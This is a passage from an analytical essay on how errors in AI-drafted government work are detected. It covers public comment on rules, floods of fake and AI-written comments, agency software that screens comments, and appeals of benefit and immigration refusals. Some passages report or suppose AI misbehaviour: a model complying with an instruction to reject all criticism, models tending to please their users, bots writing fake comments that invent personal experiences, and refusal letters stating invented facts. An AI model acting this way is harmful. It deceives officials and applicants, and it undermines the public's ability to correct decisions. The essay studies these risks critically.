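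AI drafts should also be compared with the human drafts they replace, which needed correcting too. Transformer's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* points out that legislators in Vermont and many other states have no paid staff, and quotes the view that AI may write better bills than some interns.

An internal check can catch errors only in text that passes through it. West Midlands Police had a dedicated intelligence structure, but Cooke found that some material in the October 24 report had not gone through it, and that the officer in charge of intelligence had no part in preparing the report.

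### What stays hidden in internal memos

All three documents reached the public, and each contained something that a stranger could check, such as a journal issue, a court judgment or a football result. Many internal memos are never published and contain nothing that a stranger could check. For example, a two-page memo might advise a minister to close a local benefits office, cite no sources, and include a model's summary of consultation responses that leaves out the main objection. Local people would notice the closure, but they would never see the memo.

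Freedom-of-information requests can uncover memos, emails and occasionally the prompts given to a model. But the requester has to know what to ask for, and the agency must have kept the records. Prompts may already be gone, as under the Department of Transportation's seven-day rule. US law also lets agencies withhold many internal memos written before a decision.

Leaks can expose documents that an agency would refuse to release. They depend on an insider who has the text and a reason to share it, and insiders are more likely to have a reason when a decision is already controversial. A leaked document also may not show how its errors arose. Journalists could show that the police report was wrong, but tracing the errors to Copilot required official inquiries.

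Inquiries can question staff and see confidential files, but they cannot recover everything. A West Midlands officer threw away his handwritten notes of an unrecorded video meeting with the Dutch police, so Cooke could not establish exactly what the Dutch had said. Inquiries also take a lot of work. Cooke's team collected about 200 documents and held 20 interviews, and the IOPC has examined more than 600 pieces of evidence. The report at the center of the affair was eight or nine pages long, according to Guildford in The Jewish Chronicle (2025).

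No government could investigate ordinary memos this thoroughly. The Home Affairs Committee does not normally examine the operational decisions of individual police forces, but made an exception because of the public interest in the ban. The known cases therefore come mostly from prominent documents and notorious decisions, and they don't show how often AI-drafted memos contain errors.

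## Does public comment find errors in proposed rules?

Anyone may object to most federal rules before they take effect, whereas outsiders usually have no formal right to contest an internal memo. This makes notice and comment one of the most open forms of fire-alarm oversight in US government. A retired engineer has the same right to comment as an oil company, and both can do so without a lawyer.

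The agency publishes its proposal with its reasons and the main data behind them, and outsiders usually have up to 60 days to respond. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 law that created this procedure, requires only a "concise general statement" of a rule's basis and purpose. Courts developed the agency's duty to answer significant comments from that requirement. They generally treat a comment as significant if it makes a relevant point that would call for a change in the rule if the agency accepted it, so a comment that only states opposition does not qualify.

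Comments also become part of the official record, and people who challenge the final rule in court can rely on them, according to Lawyers Defending American Democracy's *Public Commenting Tips* (2026). But courts often refuse to consider an objection that nobody raised in time. For many rules on air pollution, the Clean Air Act limits challengers to objections that someone raised with "reasonable specificity" during the comment period, unless raising them then was impracticable. An error that nobody notices during a two-month comment period may therefore survive even if someone can prove it later.

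### One wrong number in a cost estimate

Suppose an agency proposes that 4,000 small water utilities each install a contamination sensor that leases for $1,200 a year. The language model that drafts the cost estimate treats the $1,200 as a purchase price and spreads it over the sensor's ten-year life. The proposal therefore puts the total cost at $480,000 a year instead of $4.8 million. The agency values the benefits at $3 million a year, which is about six times the stated cost but less than the real cost.

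A utility manager who leases one of these sensors could spot the mistake in seconds, but few managers read the cost tables in a proposed rule. The utilities' trade association probably has someone who does. That person asks members for their invoices and attaches a dozen to a comment. Agency staff then have to find the comment, realize that it reverses the result, and compare the invoices with the estimate. They might exempt the smallest utilities, withdraw the proposal, or keep it and explain why the benefits are larger than they first thought. If they ignore the comment, the association can raise the point in court. Even if they correct the figure, the same prompt may produce the same mistake in the next proposal that involves leased equipment.

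Now suppose the model makes the opposite mistake and treats a purchase price of $1,200 as an annual fee. The estimated cost is ten times too high, and the agency is inclined to drop a worthwhile rule. The utilities have invoices that would prove the error, but they don't want to buy the sensors. The families who drink the water would benefit from the rule, but they don't know what a sensor costs. The manufacturer might point out the error, because it wants to sell sensors. If the rule instead required utilities to inspect their own pipes more often, no manufacturer would have a reason to comment, and the mistake could easily be a silent error.

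Comments should therefore be much better at exposing estimates that understate the burden on an organized industry than estimates that overstate it.

### Who comments, and what changes

Some scholars think agencies take comments only for show, after making their decisions, while others think comments inform the final rules, according to *Deliberative Rulemaking* (Wagner, West and colleagues, 2021). Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011) provide some of the most detailed evidence in *Rulemaking in the Shade*. They studied 90 rules in which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited toxic air emissions from industry, and counted who contacted the agency at each stage.

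| | Industry | Public-interest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Informal contacts with EPA before the proposal, average per rule | 84 | 0.7 |
| Average share of comments on the proposal | 81% | 4% |
| Share of rules on which the group commented | 100% | 48% |

Commenters raised an average of 22 significant issues per rule, and EPA made changes in response to 13 of them. Of the significant changes, 83% weakened the rule. EPA rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule but more than half of the requests to strengthen one.

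We would expect this pattern from the sensor example, but the study counted changes, not errors. When EPA dropped a requirement, it may have been correcting a mistake about what a factory could do or giving in to pressure. The measurements of influence are also shaky. Two people who coded the same documents often disagreed, and their agreement score for changes that favored public-interest groups was only 0.36, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Public-interest groups also put their effort into lawsuits that forced EPA to write the rules, and had little part in working out the details. EPA issued 73% of the rules under court-ordered deadlines, and Wagner and colleagues think these groups brought most or all of the lawsuits behind them.

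A study of 40 rules from four agencies, which Wagner and colleagues cite for comparison, found a smaller imbalance. Businesses sent 57% of the comments, public-interest groups 6%, and other nongovernmental organizations 22%. Air-toxics rules are unusually technical, which favors commenters who run the factories.

Commenters can have a large effect on a single rule. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Deregulation on Demand* identified 23 requests in trade associations' comments on an EPA power-plant rule from the first Trump administration and found that the agency adopted 79% of them. The center is an advocacy group that opposed the rule, and some of the requests may have matched what EPA already wanted to do.

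People who live with the effects of a rule seem to have less success getting it changed. Judge-Lord's *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking* examined a random sample of 182 rulemakings. Community groups from polluted areas and tribal governments were among the commenters least likely to get the changes they wanted, but changes were more likely when public-interest law organizations raised similar concerns. Lawyers may know how to turn a local grievance into an objection the agency has to answer, or they may choose the cases they can win.

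Agencies also find errors through contacts before publication, most of which the public never sees. An EPA official quoted by Wagner and colleagues said the agency brings industry in early because otherwise "we don't fully understand what the hell we are regulating." If an agency drafts a rule in 20 minutes, as the Department of Transportation's general counsel wanted, and skips those conversations, the published proposal will contain mistakes that a phone call would have caught, and commenters will have more errors to find. Outsiders without connections would at least see the draft at the same time as industry.

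### Which floods of comments do damage?

Agencies received far fewer comments when the EPA rules were new. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) counted the comments that agencies published on regulations.gov, the website most of them use. The average rose from about 46,000 a year in 2000–2007 to 1.52 million a year in 2016–2025. A few controversial proposals account for much of the total, and proposals with thousands of comments are becoming more common.

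Marcum and Paine point out that the APA does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. In principle, 100,000 letters against the sensor rule have no more legal force than one, and a single letter with an invoice has more. A large volume of comments can still make errors harder to detect if it hides the useful comments, adds false evidence, or sways officials who count letters anyway.

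The largest known flood of comments came in 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received more than 22 million on its proposal to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. New York Attorney General Letitia James concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press. About 8.5 million of the fake comments came from a campaign for repeal, in which broadband companies paid more than $4 million to "lead generators", firms that collect people's details for marketing. James found no evidence that the companies knew about the fraud, according to Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021). Another 7.7 million, against repeal, apparently came from one college student in California, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*.

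Most of these comments were easy to recognize as mass-produced. Weiss's *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished* shows how one campaign varied its letters by swapping phrases. A sentence with eight slots and three options for each has 3⁸, or 6,561, versions, but all of them share a structure that software can detect. Researchers who removed comments with such patterns estimated that only about 800,000 of the comments were likely unique and authentic, and that more than 99% of those supported net neutrality. The FCC still repealed the rules, by three votes to two.

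Duplicate comments can be genuine. Judge-Lord's *Public Pressure* matched millions of comments to the campaigns behind them and found that public-interest organizations, not fake grassroots campaigns, had mobilized most of them. People who sign a form letter usually mean what it says. Duplicates also do little harm to error detection, because an agency can read one copy and count the rest, as EPA already does. For one recent rule on which waters federal law protects, EPA posted 47 representative letters in place of what were probably more than 100,000 similar ones, according to *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad 2026). Mass campaigns may not persuade agencies much either. Judge-Lord's *Policy Influence* found little evidence that they made lobbying more successful.

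The official comment totals have been unreliable for a simpler reason that doesn't involve language models. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file to a comment on regulations.gov could state how many people it represented, up to 999,999, and the site added that number to the total. Marcum and Haddad tried this on a Bureau of Land Management proposal, and the count rose from 310 to more than a million. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposed White House rule about federal grants, but the government had posted fewer than 165,000.

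#### Comments with invented experiences

Unique fake comments are a greater threat than duplicates. In October 2019, Weiss had a bot write and submit comments on Idaho's request for a federal waiver to change its Medicaid program, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. A waiver request is not a proposed rule, but the comment process was similar. The bot used the smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model that is tiny by current standards. Its 1,001 comments made up 55.3% of the 1,810 the government received, and Weiss then withdrew them. When 108 online workers tried to tell the bot's comments from the others, they classified the fake ones correctly 49.63% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

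Some of the fake comments described personal experiences. Federal officials must reject a waiver that does not serve Medicaid's purposes, so an account of how someone lost their insurance because of a similar change is relevant evidence. An official who cannot tell which accounts are real may discount them all. Fake identities therefore do the most damage to error detection when the evidence is the commenter's own word. A fake name does no harm to a comment that points out a wrong page number, because the official can check the page.

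#### The Southern California campaign

In June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution around Los Angeles, voted 7 to 5 to reject two rules that would have put a fee on new gas furnaces and water heaters. *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a *Los Angeles Times* article reprinted by Government Technology, reports that the agency had received more than 20,000 emails against the rules through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform. Most items on the board's agenda attract fewer than ten comments.

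It is unproven that these emails were AI-generated, though many accounts, including Skerry's memo for Public Citizen, say they were. CiviClick's chief executive denies that the company used AI in this campaign, according to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* There is stronger but still limited evidence that some people never agreed to send a letter. Staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Five replied, of whom two had sent their letters and three knew nothing about them. Even if those five were typical, the true share of unauthorized letters could be from about 15% to 95%. One email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his agency had written. In March 2026, California lawmakers asked the state's attorney general to investigate, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign*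 (2026).

Agency insiders told the *Los Angeles Times* that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. The consultant who ran the campaign has also claimed credit, though he had an obvious reason to. Almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge in court any penalties on gas appliances. The board includes elected politicians, who may care how many people object, whatever their reasons. The campaign may have changed the decision, but there is no sign that it exposed or hid an error in the agency's analysis.

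#### Real people who use AI

A commenter who uses a model to write about a real problem is using notice and comment as intended. The utility manager with the lease could photograph her invoice, ask a model to find the relevant line in a 300-page proposal, and submit a precise objection that evening.

Models could help public-interest groups even more. In the second version of the sensor example, an environmental group wants the rule but doesn't know that the cost estimate is ten times too high. If the price list is public, a model could check every figure in the estimate against it and find the mistake. The group would then have the knowledge and the motive to report it. Industry can use the same models, but it often already knows what equipment costs, so it has less to gain.

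Some critics whom Skerry cites expect AI to produce more comments without improving them. Receiving a comment would then be weaker evidence that something is wrong with a rule, as with any complaint that becomes easier to make. Agencies can still judge a comment by the evidence attached to it, but only if a person or a program reads that evidence. Public Citizen does not want to ban people from using AI to write or edit comments, but it wants better ways to identify fraudulent ones.

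### When software reads the comments

Agencies increasingly use AI to process public comments. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has a generative AI tool that judges whether each commenter supports a proposed rule, opposes it or is neutral, according to SEJ. This could help officials describe public opinion, but it would not flag the error if a utilities' association supported the sensor rule in principle but reported that the rule's cost estimate was wrong.

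Cary Coglianese, who studies regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, told a panel that contractors used to photocopy public comments, cut them up and sort the pieces into categories. Language tools now do this quickly and "rather effectively", he said, according to Government Executive. Even without AI, officials who must explain a rule have rarely read every comment themselves.

A hypothetical example shows how much good screening software could help. Suppose an agency receives 100,000 different comments, and 50 of them make a point that should change the rule. Reading them all at two minutes each would take more than 3,300 hours. If staff have time for only 5,000 and choose them at random, they can expect to find two or three of the 50. If software instead passes on 90% of the important comments and 1% of the others, staff will see 45 of the 50 and have about 1,045 comments to read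 in total, which would take about 35 hours.

When choosing which comments to read, staff would probably start with long ones from organizations they know. They would find a trade association's letter this way, but not a two-paragraph note from an unknown engineer. People without a reputation may therefore gain the most from a tool that reads every comment.

The evidence for this argument is weak so far. Coglianese gave a judgment, not a measured error rate, and no published figures show how many important comments the CDC's tool or the Transportation Department's misses. Rereading a few hundred discarded comments would reveal little, because in the example only five of almost 99,000 matter. An agency could instead add 100 comments its experts already know are important and count how many the software forwards. Better information may follow, because the Administrative Conference of the United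 States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, asked the public in October 2026 how agencies process comments.

Officials can also use software to filter out comments on purpose. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights warned at the same panel that officials could tell a model to ignore every comment that mentions race or gender. Officials could give employees the same order, but then many people would know about it, and one of them might object or tell a reporter.

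#### Replies that nobody thought about

Agencies can also use AI to draft responses to public comments, as DOGE proposed with its deregulation tool. In *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright* (2025), Americans for Prosperity Foundation questions whether AI-drafted responses that an employee reviews afterwards would count as meaningful consideration of the comments. The foundation raises this doubt even though it favors deregulation and welcomes the use of AI to review old rules.

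In *Ticking the Boxes*, Aida imagines the housing department using the tool for a whole rule, from the proposal to the final notice, with a person reviewing each draft. The replies to comments might be longer and more individual than usual, and the public would probably credit officials with taking more care. But possibly nobody at the department would have read even the best comments in full or discussed them with a colleague. An official who only approves a finished defense of a weak position may not develop the doubts that writing it could have raised.

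An agency could make this worse by prompting a model to "rebut and reject all critical comments", and the model would probably comply. A manager can give an employee the same instruction, but the employee may start to have qualms while writing. Aida adds that models tend to please their users, so even a neutral prompt might produce a more closed-minded reply than a person would write.

One could answer Aida that officials often ignore comments too, because they become attached to proposals they have spent months on. Aida accepts that this may happen but doubts that it always does, and Wagner and colleagues found that EPA made changes on more than half of the significant issues. Faster drafting could also weaken the attachment, because an official who spent 20 minutes on a proposal has less work to defend than one who spent two years.

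The disagreement depends partly on what comments are for. If the aim is to correct the price of a sensor, it hardly matters whether an official reflected on the objection. A model could use the invoices to identify the $1,200 as an annual charge and recalculate the total, perhaps more reliably than a tired analyst. Aida's concern is stronger when commenters ask the agency to weigh one group's safety against another's costs, because somebody accountable should make that choice. It is also stronger when the agency does not want to find errors, because a model instructed to rebut the association's comment could write a fluent defense of the $1,200 estimate.

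Outsiders cannot easily tell these uses apart by reading the published reply. Aida therefore recommends that agencies disclose when they use AI to handle comments, and perhaps which models and prompts they use. A prompt that instructed the model to reject all criticism would be far easier to challenge than a polite, detailed answer. The argument is hypothetical, since Aida gives no example of an agency that has answered comments this way.

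### Rules issued without prior comment

Public comment can find errors only if the agency asks for comments. The APA's good-cause exception lets an agency skip this step if it finds, and briefly explains in the rule, that asking would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest." For example, an aviation regulator that discovers a dangerous crack in an aircraft part should not have to wait two months for comments before ordering inspections.

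Agencies can skip the proposal by issuing several kinds of rule. Leahey (2026), in *Recent Rulemakings Reviewed*, lists interim-final rules, on which agencies take comments only after issuing them in final form, as well as temporary rules and the direct final rules that DOGE offered to housing officials. By Leahey's count, agencies published 725 final rules but only 407 proposals in October 2024, September 2026 and October 2026. If those months are typical and each final rule needs its own proposal, roughly two in five final rules never had one. Many of those rules are probably routine.

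Rules that originally went through comment can also be changed without it. EPA later revised 63 of the 90 air-toxics rules, about five times each on average. Wagner and colleagues found that, on average, fewer than two of the revisions to each rule went through notice and comment.

On April 9, 2025, President Trump issued a memorandum, *Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations*, that encouraged agencies to use the good-cause exception much more widely. It told them to identify regulations that conflict with recent Supreme Court decisions and to repeal them without notice and comment where the exception allows. It argued that keeping an unlawful regulation in force is contrary to the public interest, and that comments are unnecessary when the law requires repeal.

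The argument for skipping public comment works if the regulation is clearly unlawful. No comment could justify keeping a rule that the Supreme Court has plainly ruled out, and a delay would leave people bound by it. But whether a regulation conflicts with a decision about a different law is often disputed, and comments let outsiders show that the agency has misread the decision. If a tool like SweetREX misreads a statute and the agency then repeals the regulation without asking for comments, nobody outside the agency can correct the mistake before the repeal takes effect.

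Skipping comment shuts out the general public more than companies, which can still talk to officials informally. EPA recently gave makers of coke, a fuel distilled from coal, up to two more years to meet a requirement to track a cancer-causing pollutant around their plants. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Records Show Industry Sway On Toxic Emissions Rollback* cites internal documents showing that the companies helped the agency make the case for the delay, while the general public had no part in it. Madeline Darnell, a retiree in Pittsburgh who had welcomed the original plan, said the change surprised her.

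An interim-final rule lets the public comment after it takes effect. By then, the agency has publicly committed itself and companies may have changed their plans, so correcting an error means undoing a decision.

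## How many people with a wrong decision complain?

Thousands of people can object to a proposed rule, but usually only one person can contest the refusal of a benefit or a visa, and a wrong refusal stands if that person does nothing.

Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions a year, and 5,000 of them wrongly go against the applicant.

| Step | Share who take it | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Receive a wrong decision | | 5,000 |
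| Notice the error | 30% | 1,500 |
| Appeal | 20% | 300 |
| Win | 70% | 210 |

Appeals correct 210 of the 5,000 errors, or about 4%. The agency's managers see that appeals have overturned only 0.2% of their decisions, but the true error rate is 24 times as high.

A better tribunal would not help much, because even if all 300 appeals succeeded, they would correct only 6% of the errors. If everyone who noticed an error appealed, the same tribunal would correct 1,050 errors, or 21%.

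### Appeal rates in two large programs

Statistics on large insurance and benefit programs show how often people contest unfavorable decisions, though they do not separate AI-drafted decisions from the rest. Whether people contest a decision probably depends more on the letter, the deadline and the money at stake than on who drafted the text.

Private insurers run Medicare Advantage plans, which cover people in Medicare, the US public health insurance program mainly for older people. Many treatments need the insurer's approval in advance. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organization KFF, found that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part, so appeals overturned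 about 9% of all denials. The share of denials appealed ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS, so a patient's chance of contesting a denial may depend heavily on the insurer.

Britain has more detailed figures for Personal Independence Payment (PIP), which helps people with the extra costs of a long-term illness or disability. Claimants who disagree with a decision must ask the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) to reconsider it before they can appeal to an independent tribunal. DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) follows initial decisions and reviews of existing awards in England and Wales from January 2021 to December 2025 through both stages.

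| | Initial decisions | Award reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions after an assessment | 3.6 million | 2.6 million |
| Claimant asked for reconsideration | 20% | 12% |
| Completed reconsiderations that changed the award | 16% | 28% |
| Claimant appealed | 7% | 4% |
| Appeals that DWP conceded before a hearing | 19% | 45% |
| Hearings that the claimant won | 65% | 80% |
| All decisions overturned at a hearing | 3% | 1% |

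The 3.6 million initial decisions include awards as well as refusals. Even if every appeal came from someone DWP had refused outright, only about 15% of refusals would have reached the tribunal.

Many claimants did not appeal after reconsideration left their award unchanged. Of the completed reconsiderations of initial decisions, 16% changed the award and 34% were followed by an appeal. At least half, or roughly 350,000 cases, had therefore ended with no change and no appeal by March 2026. If all of those claimants had appealed and even one in five had won, the tribunal would have corrected another 70,000 decisions.

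### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

People choose whether to appeal, so appealed decisions are not a fair sample of all decisions. Most decisions could therefore be right even when claimants win 65% or 80% of their hearings.

At the 2024 rates, patients appeal 115 of every 1,000 Medicare Advantage denials and win 93 of those appeals, or 81%. If everyone with a wrong denial appealed, the other 885 denials were correct and the error rate was 9%. If all 885 were wrong and the patients gave up, the error rate was 98%. The appeal figures are consistent with any error rate from 9% to 98%, even if insurers decide every appeal correctly. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which suggests that fewer than 81% of all denials were wrong, but the figures don't show how many fewer.

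The reversal rate can also be higher where appeals overturn a smaller share of all decisions. PIP claimants won a larger share of their hearings after award reviews than after initial decisions, but hearings overturned 1% of all reviews, compared with 3% of all initial decisions.

A reversal does not always mean that the first decision-maker made a mistake, either. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked the documents needed to justify the treatment. The rules on appeals matter too. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which gives the insurer a reason to look harder the first time. Medicaid plans run by private insurers and plans sold under the Affordable Care Act have no such automatic review. In 2025 the largest insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid and 43%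 in Affordable Care Act plans, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). (The 67% covers fewer insurers and only non-urgent requests, so it does not show a fall from 80.7% the year before.)

Finding the true error rate requires checking decisions that nobody appealed. Agencies usually check a sample of these decisions, but Michigan once checked them all.

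### The Michigan fraud findings

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) began handling the state's unemployment insurance in late 2013. MiDAS, which was not a language model, checked claimants' records for discrepancies and could issue a fraud finding without any employee taking part. Michigan Public (2015) reported that the state unemployment agency recorded more than 26,000 fraud cases in 2014, over five times the yearly average. The penalty was four times the alleged overpayment, plus interest. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, after which the agency could take money from their wages and tax refunds without going to court.

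Those who did appeal usually won. The state's auditor found that judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings they reviewed, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer failed* (2016). They reversed, dismissed or modified the other 92%, or sent them back to the agency.

Michigan eventually reviewed every fraud finding from October 2013 to August 2015 that nobody had appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results.

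| Type of fraud finding | Cases | Share reversed in the review |
|---|---|---|
| Settled through an appeal | 4,955 | Not part of the review |
| Never appealed, decided by the computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Never appealed, started by the computer and passed to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

An earlier figure of 93%, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported, came from a check of only some of the cases.

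Only about 7% of the findings had gone through an appeal. The review reversed 43,928 of the others, according to *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*, an article from SBAM, a Michigan business association. Even if all 4,955 appeals had succeeded, they would have corrected only about 10% of the wrongful findings. In this case the high reversal rate was a good warning, since most of the uncontested findings were also wrong.

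The second and third rows also suggest that a human investigator helped, but 44% is still a terrible error rate for accusations of fraud. The agency may have sent investigators a different kind of case, so the gap between 85% and 44% does not measure how many errors the investigators prevented.

Some people may have stayed silent because the accusation was partly true. In most of the reversed cases, the claimant had been overpaid but had not intended to defraud anyone. A person who knows about an overpayment may accept a demand for repayment without realizing that it comes with a separate finding of fraud. Something similar happened to Lucente, a Michigan claimant whose case appears on FindLaw. He admitted that he had not been eligible for some of his benefits, but said he learned of the fraud penalties only when he phoned to ask how much he owed. The agency rejected his appeal because it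 was late.

The notices made the problem worse. A man named Risk, who has had fraud findings thrown out, told Northern Express that in most cases the agency never described the alleged fraud, and that he often learned the details only at the hearing. In a second state audit, auditors said the agency needed to explain better why it was accusing people (FOX 17, *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings*, 2016). The Associated Press (2017) reported that plaintiffs in a class action also alleged that the system had sent questions to online accounts that claimants never looked at.

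The few people who appealed helped the others. Their success rate gave the auditor strong evidence, and Representative Sander Levin then called for a review of every automated finding. But appealing required a lot of effort. Deb Fragel, who helps claimants, told FOX 17 that people took time off work to attend hearings in person, only to learn on arrival that the judge had dismissed the case. The lawsuit began in 2015 and ended in a $20 million settlement, and a judge gave it final approval in January 2024, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024).

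### Why people leave a wrong decision alone

DWP's *PIP Mandatory Reconsiderations* (2026) reports interviews with 37 claimants: 17 had asked for a reconsideration and 20 had not. Some of the 20 were satisfied with their award. Others were exhausted after the application or thought a challenge would change nothing. "If you challenge something, it's a fight," said one, who had scored zero points.

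Some people did not know they could challenge the decision. The letter explained how, but a few claimants could not remember reading this, and others understood the procedure only after reading the letter several times or getting help. Claimants had one month to act, and many did not realize they could ask for more time. They could apply by phone or post but not online. One waited an hour and 45 minutes on the phone, and another, who was ill, had to go into work to print the form. People with anxiety found it stressful to describe their health to a stranger on the phone.

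These obstacles have little to do with whether the decision was right. A claimant with a strong case may give up because they have no printer, while a healthier or angrier claimant carries on with a weak one. Several people who challenged their decision had reacted badly to the letter's blunt tone, and a few used the procedure mainly to express their anger. A language model that made refusal letters warmer might therefore reduce complaints without improving the decisions.

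The 37 interviews show what can stop people from complaining, but they are too few to show how common each obstacle is. DWP's statistics give a rough idea of how much help matters once someone has complained. In 2019 the department began contacting claimants during reconsiderations, where appropriate, to collect more evidence. The share of reconsiderations that changed the award rose from 23% in January to 39% in December. There was no comparison group, so other changes may have contributed. The share was back down to 26% in the quarter ending April 2026.

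That policy could not help people who never complained. Some interviewees suggested enclosing the reconsideration form with the decision letter. DWP could do this for a random half of claimants and compare how many in each half challenged the decision and how many of those succeeded. If claimants who were sent the form challenged more often and succeeded at the same rate, enclosing it would have uncovered errors that DWP was missing.

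### Rights to reasons and to complain

A right of appeal is of little use to someone who doesn't know the reasons for the decision. Since July 2025, Canada's immigration department (IRCC) has sent most refused temporary residence applicants a note by the officer who made the decision. It extended this to most permanent residence applications in May 2026, according to IRCC's *Explaining application refusals* (2025).

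The note may be incomplete, because the department can remove sensitive parts. IRCC tells people who go to court to state that they have *not* received the reasons, even if they have the note, so that the court can request the full version. A lawyer would probably know to do this, but someone without one could easily assume that the note was complete.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main EU privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions for contracts, for consent, and for decisions that a law authorizes with suitable safeguards. Under the first two exceptions, the person can still give their own view, contest the decision and demand that a human step in.

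Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which limits its use against AI-drafted decisions. In the invented example of Ana, who was refused help with rent, the agency could say that a person made the decision if an official approved the letter. Ana could reply that approving a draft without reading the file is not a real decision, but she would need to know whether the official had read it.

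The EU's AI Act adds two rights. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act can complain to the national authority that enforces it. The authority might investigate the AI system, but it would not decide whether Ana gets her rent. Article 86 is closer to what she needs. When an organization relies on the output of certain high-risk AI systems for a decision that seriously affects someone, that person can ask it to explain clearly the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

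Under the Act as adopted in 2024, both articles apply from August 2, 2026. But Article 86 depends on the rules for high-risk systems, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone, so people may have to wait longer to use it. Systems that assess eligibility for public benefits are on the Act's high-risk list. A tool that only writes up a decision an official has already made may not count as high-risk, because the Act exempts some systems that do not materially influence the outcome. Ana's official decided to refuse her before the model wrote anything, so Article 86 might not cover the letter, although it might cover the fraud score behind it.

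### Refusals that contain invented facts

In February 2026, Canada's immigration department (IRCC) refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a French scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing who worked at McMaster University. The refusal letter listed wiring control circuits and building robot panels among her duties, though she had never done or claimed to do either. A disclaimer in the letter disclosed that the department had used generative AI and stated that an officer had verified the content. Adé's lawyer asked how any human could have read that description and thought it matched his client. He requested reconsideration, and the department reopened the file. *When AI gets it wrong* (Powell, 2026), a lawyer's newspaper column, recounts the case from the *Toronto Star*.

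The model may have invented the duties, but an officer could also have mixed up two files. According to IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*, the department had said in 2025 that it did not allow generative AI to support decisions on applications but did use it to write summaries. Those two uses are hard to keep apart in practice, because an invented detail in a summary can lead an officer who reads it to refuse the application.

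Adé was well placed to complain because the false statement was in the letter, she knew her own job, and she had a lawyer. The mistake was also absurd, which made it easier to recognize as an invention. If the letter had falsely said that she mainly taught, the error would have been much harder to recognize, because she did teach at the university as well as doing research. The department could also have defended that statement as a judgment about her documents.

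The Center for Progressive Reform's *AI as ‘Arbitrary’ Intelligence* cites an equally obvious mistake in Arkansas, where an older automated system cut an amputee's home care because the patient had no "foot problems". Absurd errors are the most likely to reach a lawyer or a newspaper, so the known cases probably make AI errors look easier to catch than they are.

In another Canadian case, a tribunal quoted a Federal Court ruling that does not exist. In 2024, it took away the refugee status of a man named Horvath because he had been convicted in Hungary of harassing his ex-partner, and it used the ruling to show that harassment was a serious enough crime. Horvath said that the police force he used to work for had made up the charges. Judge Angus Grant sent the case back in November 2026 (Mach, 2026, *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status*).

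The quotation looks like a hallucination, but there is no evidence that AI produced it. Horvath's lawyer thinks the adjudicator was careless, and the tribunal directs its members not to use AI when writing decisions. Grant could correct the decision without settling where the quotation came from, because he could see that it was missing from the court's rulings and concerned the central issue. Whether it was a shared-cause error therefore remained open.

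### Appeals written with AI

Language models can help with several obstacles that DWP's interviewees described, for example by translating a confusing letter or finding the deadline in it. In the invented example of 100,000 decisions, suppose this help doubles both the share of people who notice an error and the share of those people who then appeal. If 70% of these appeals still succeed, they correct 840 errors instead of 210, or 17% of all errors. The gain would be smaller if weak appeals also increased and left the tribunal less time for each case.

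*AI Reshaping Canada's Immigration Fraud Battle* (Alota, 2026) reports that Canada's immigration department (IRCC) confirmed in 2026 that applicants and their representatives increasingly use AI for letters, forms and personal narratives. The department has also found fraudulent applications made with AI, but it did not disclose how many. This evidence concerns applications, and people may behave differently when they appeal.

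If AI were already causing a surge in challenges, it would probably show up in PIP, because claimants can challenge a decision by phone or letter. DWP received 74,000 requests for reconsideration in the quarter ending April 2026, 10% more than a year earlier. But it also refused roughly 20% more new claims, which could explain the whole increase. The quarterly record is still 81,000, set in autumn 2019, three years before ChatGPT appeared. Success rates have not obviously moved either. Reconsiderations changed 26% of awards in the latest quarter, compared with 28% over the past five years.

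The American figures are older but similar. People appealed 7.5% of Medicare Advantage denials in 2019, 11.7% in 2023 and 11.5% in 2024, when chatbots were already popular. Doctors' offices file many of these appeals, so the figures may be a poor guide to patients who write their own.

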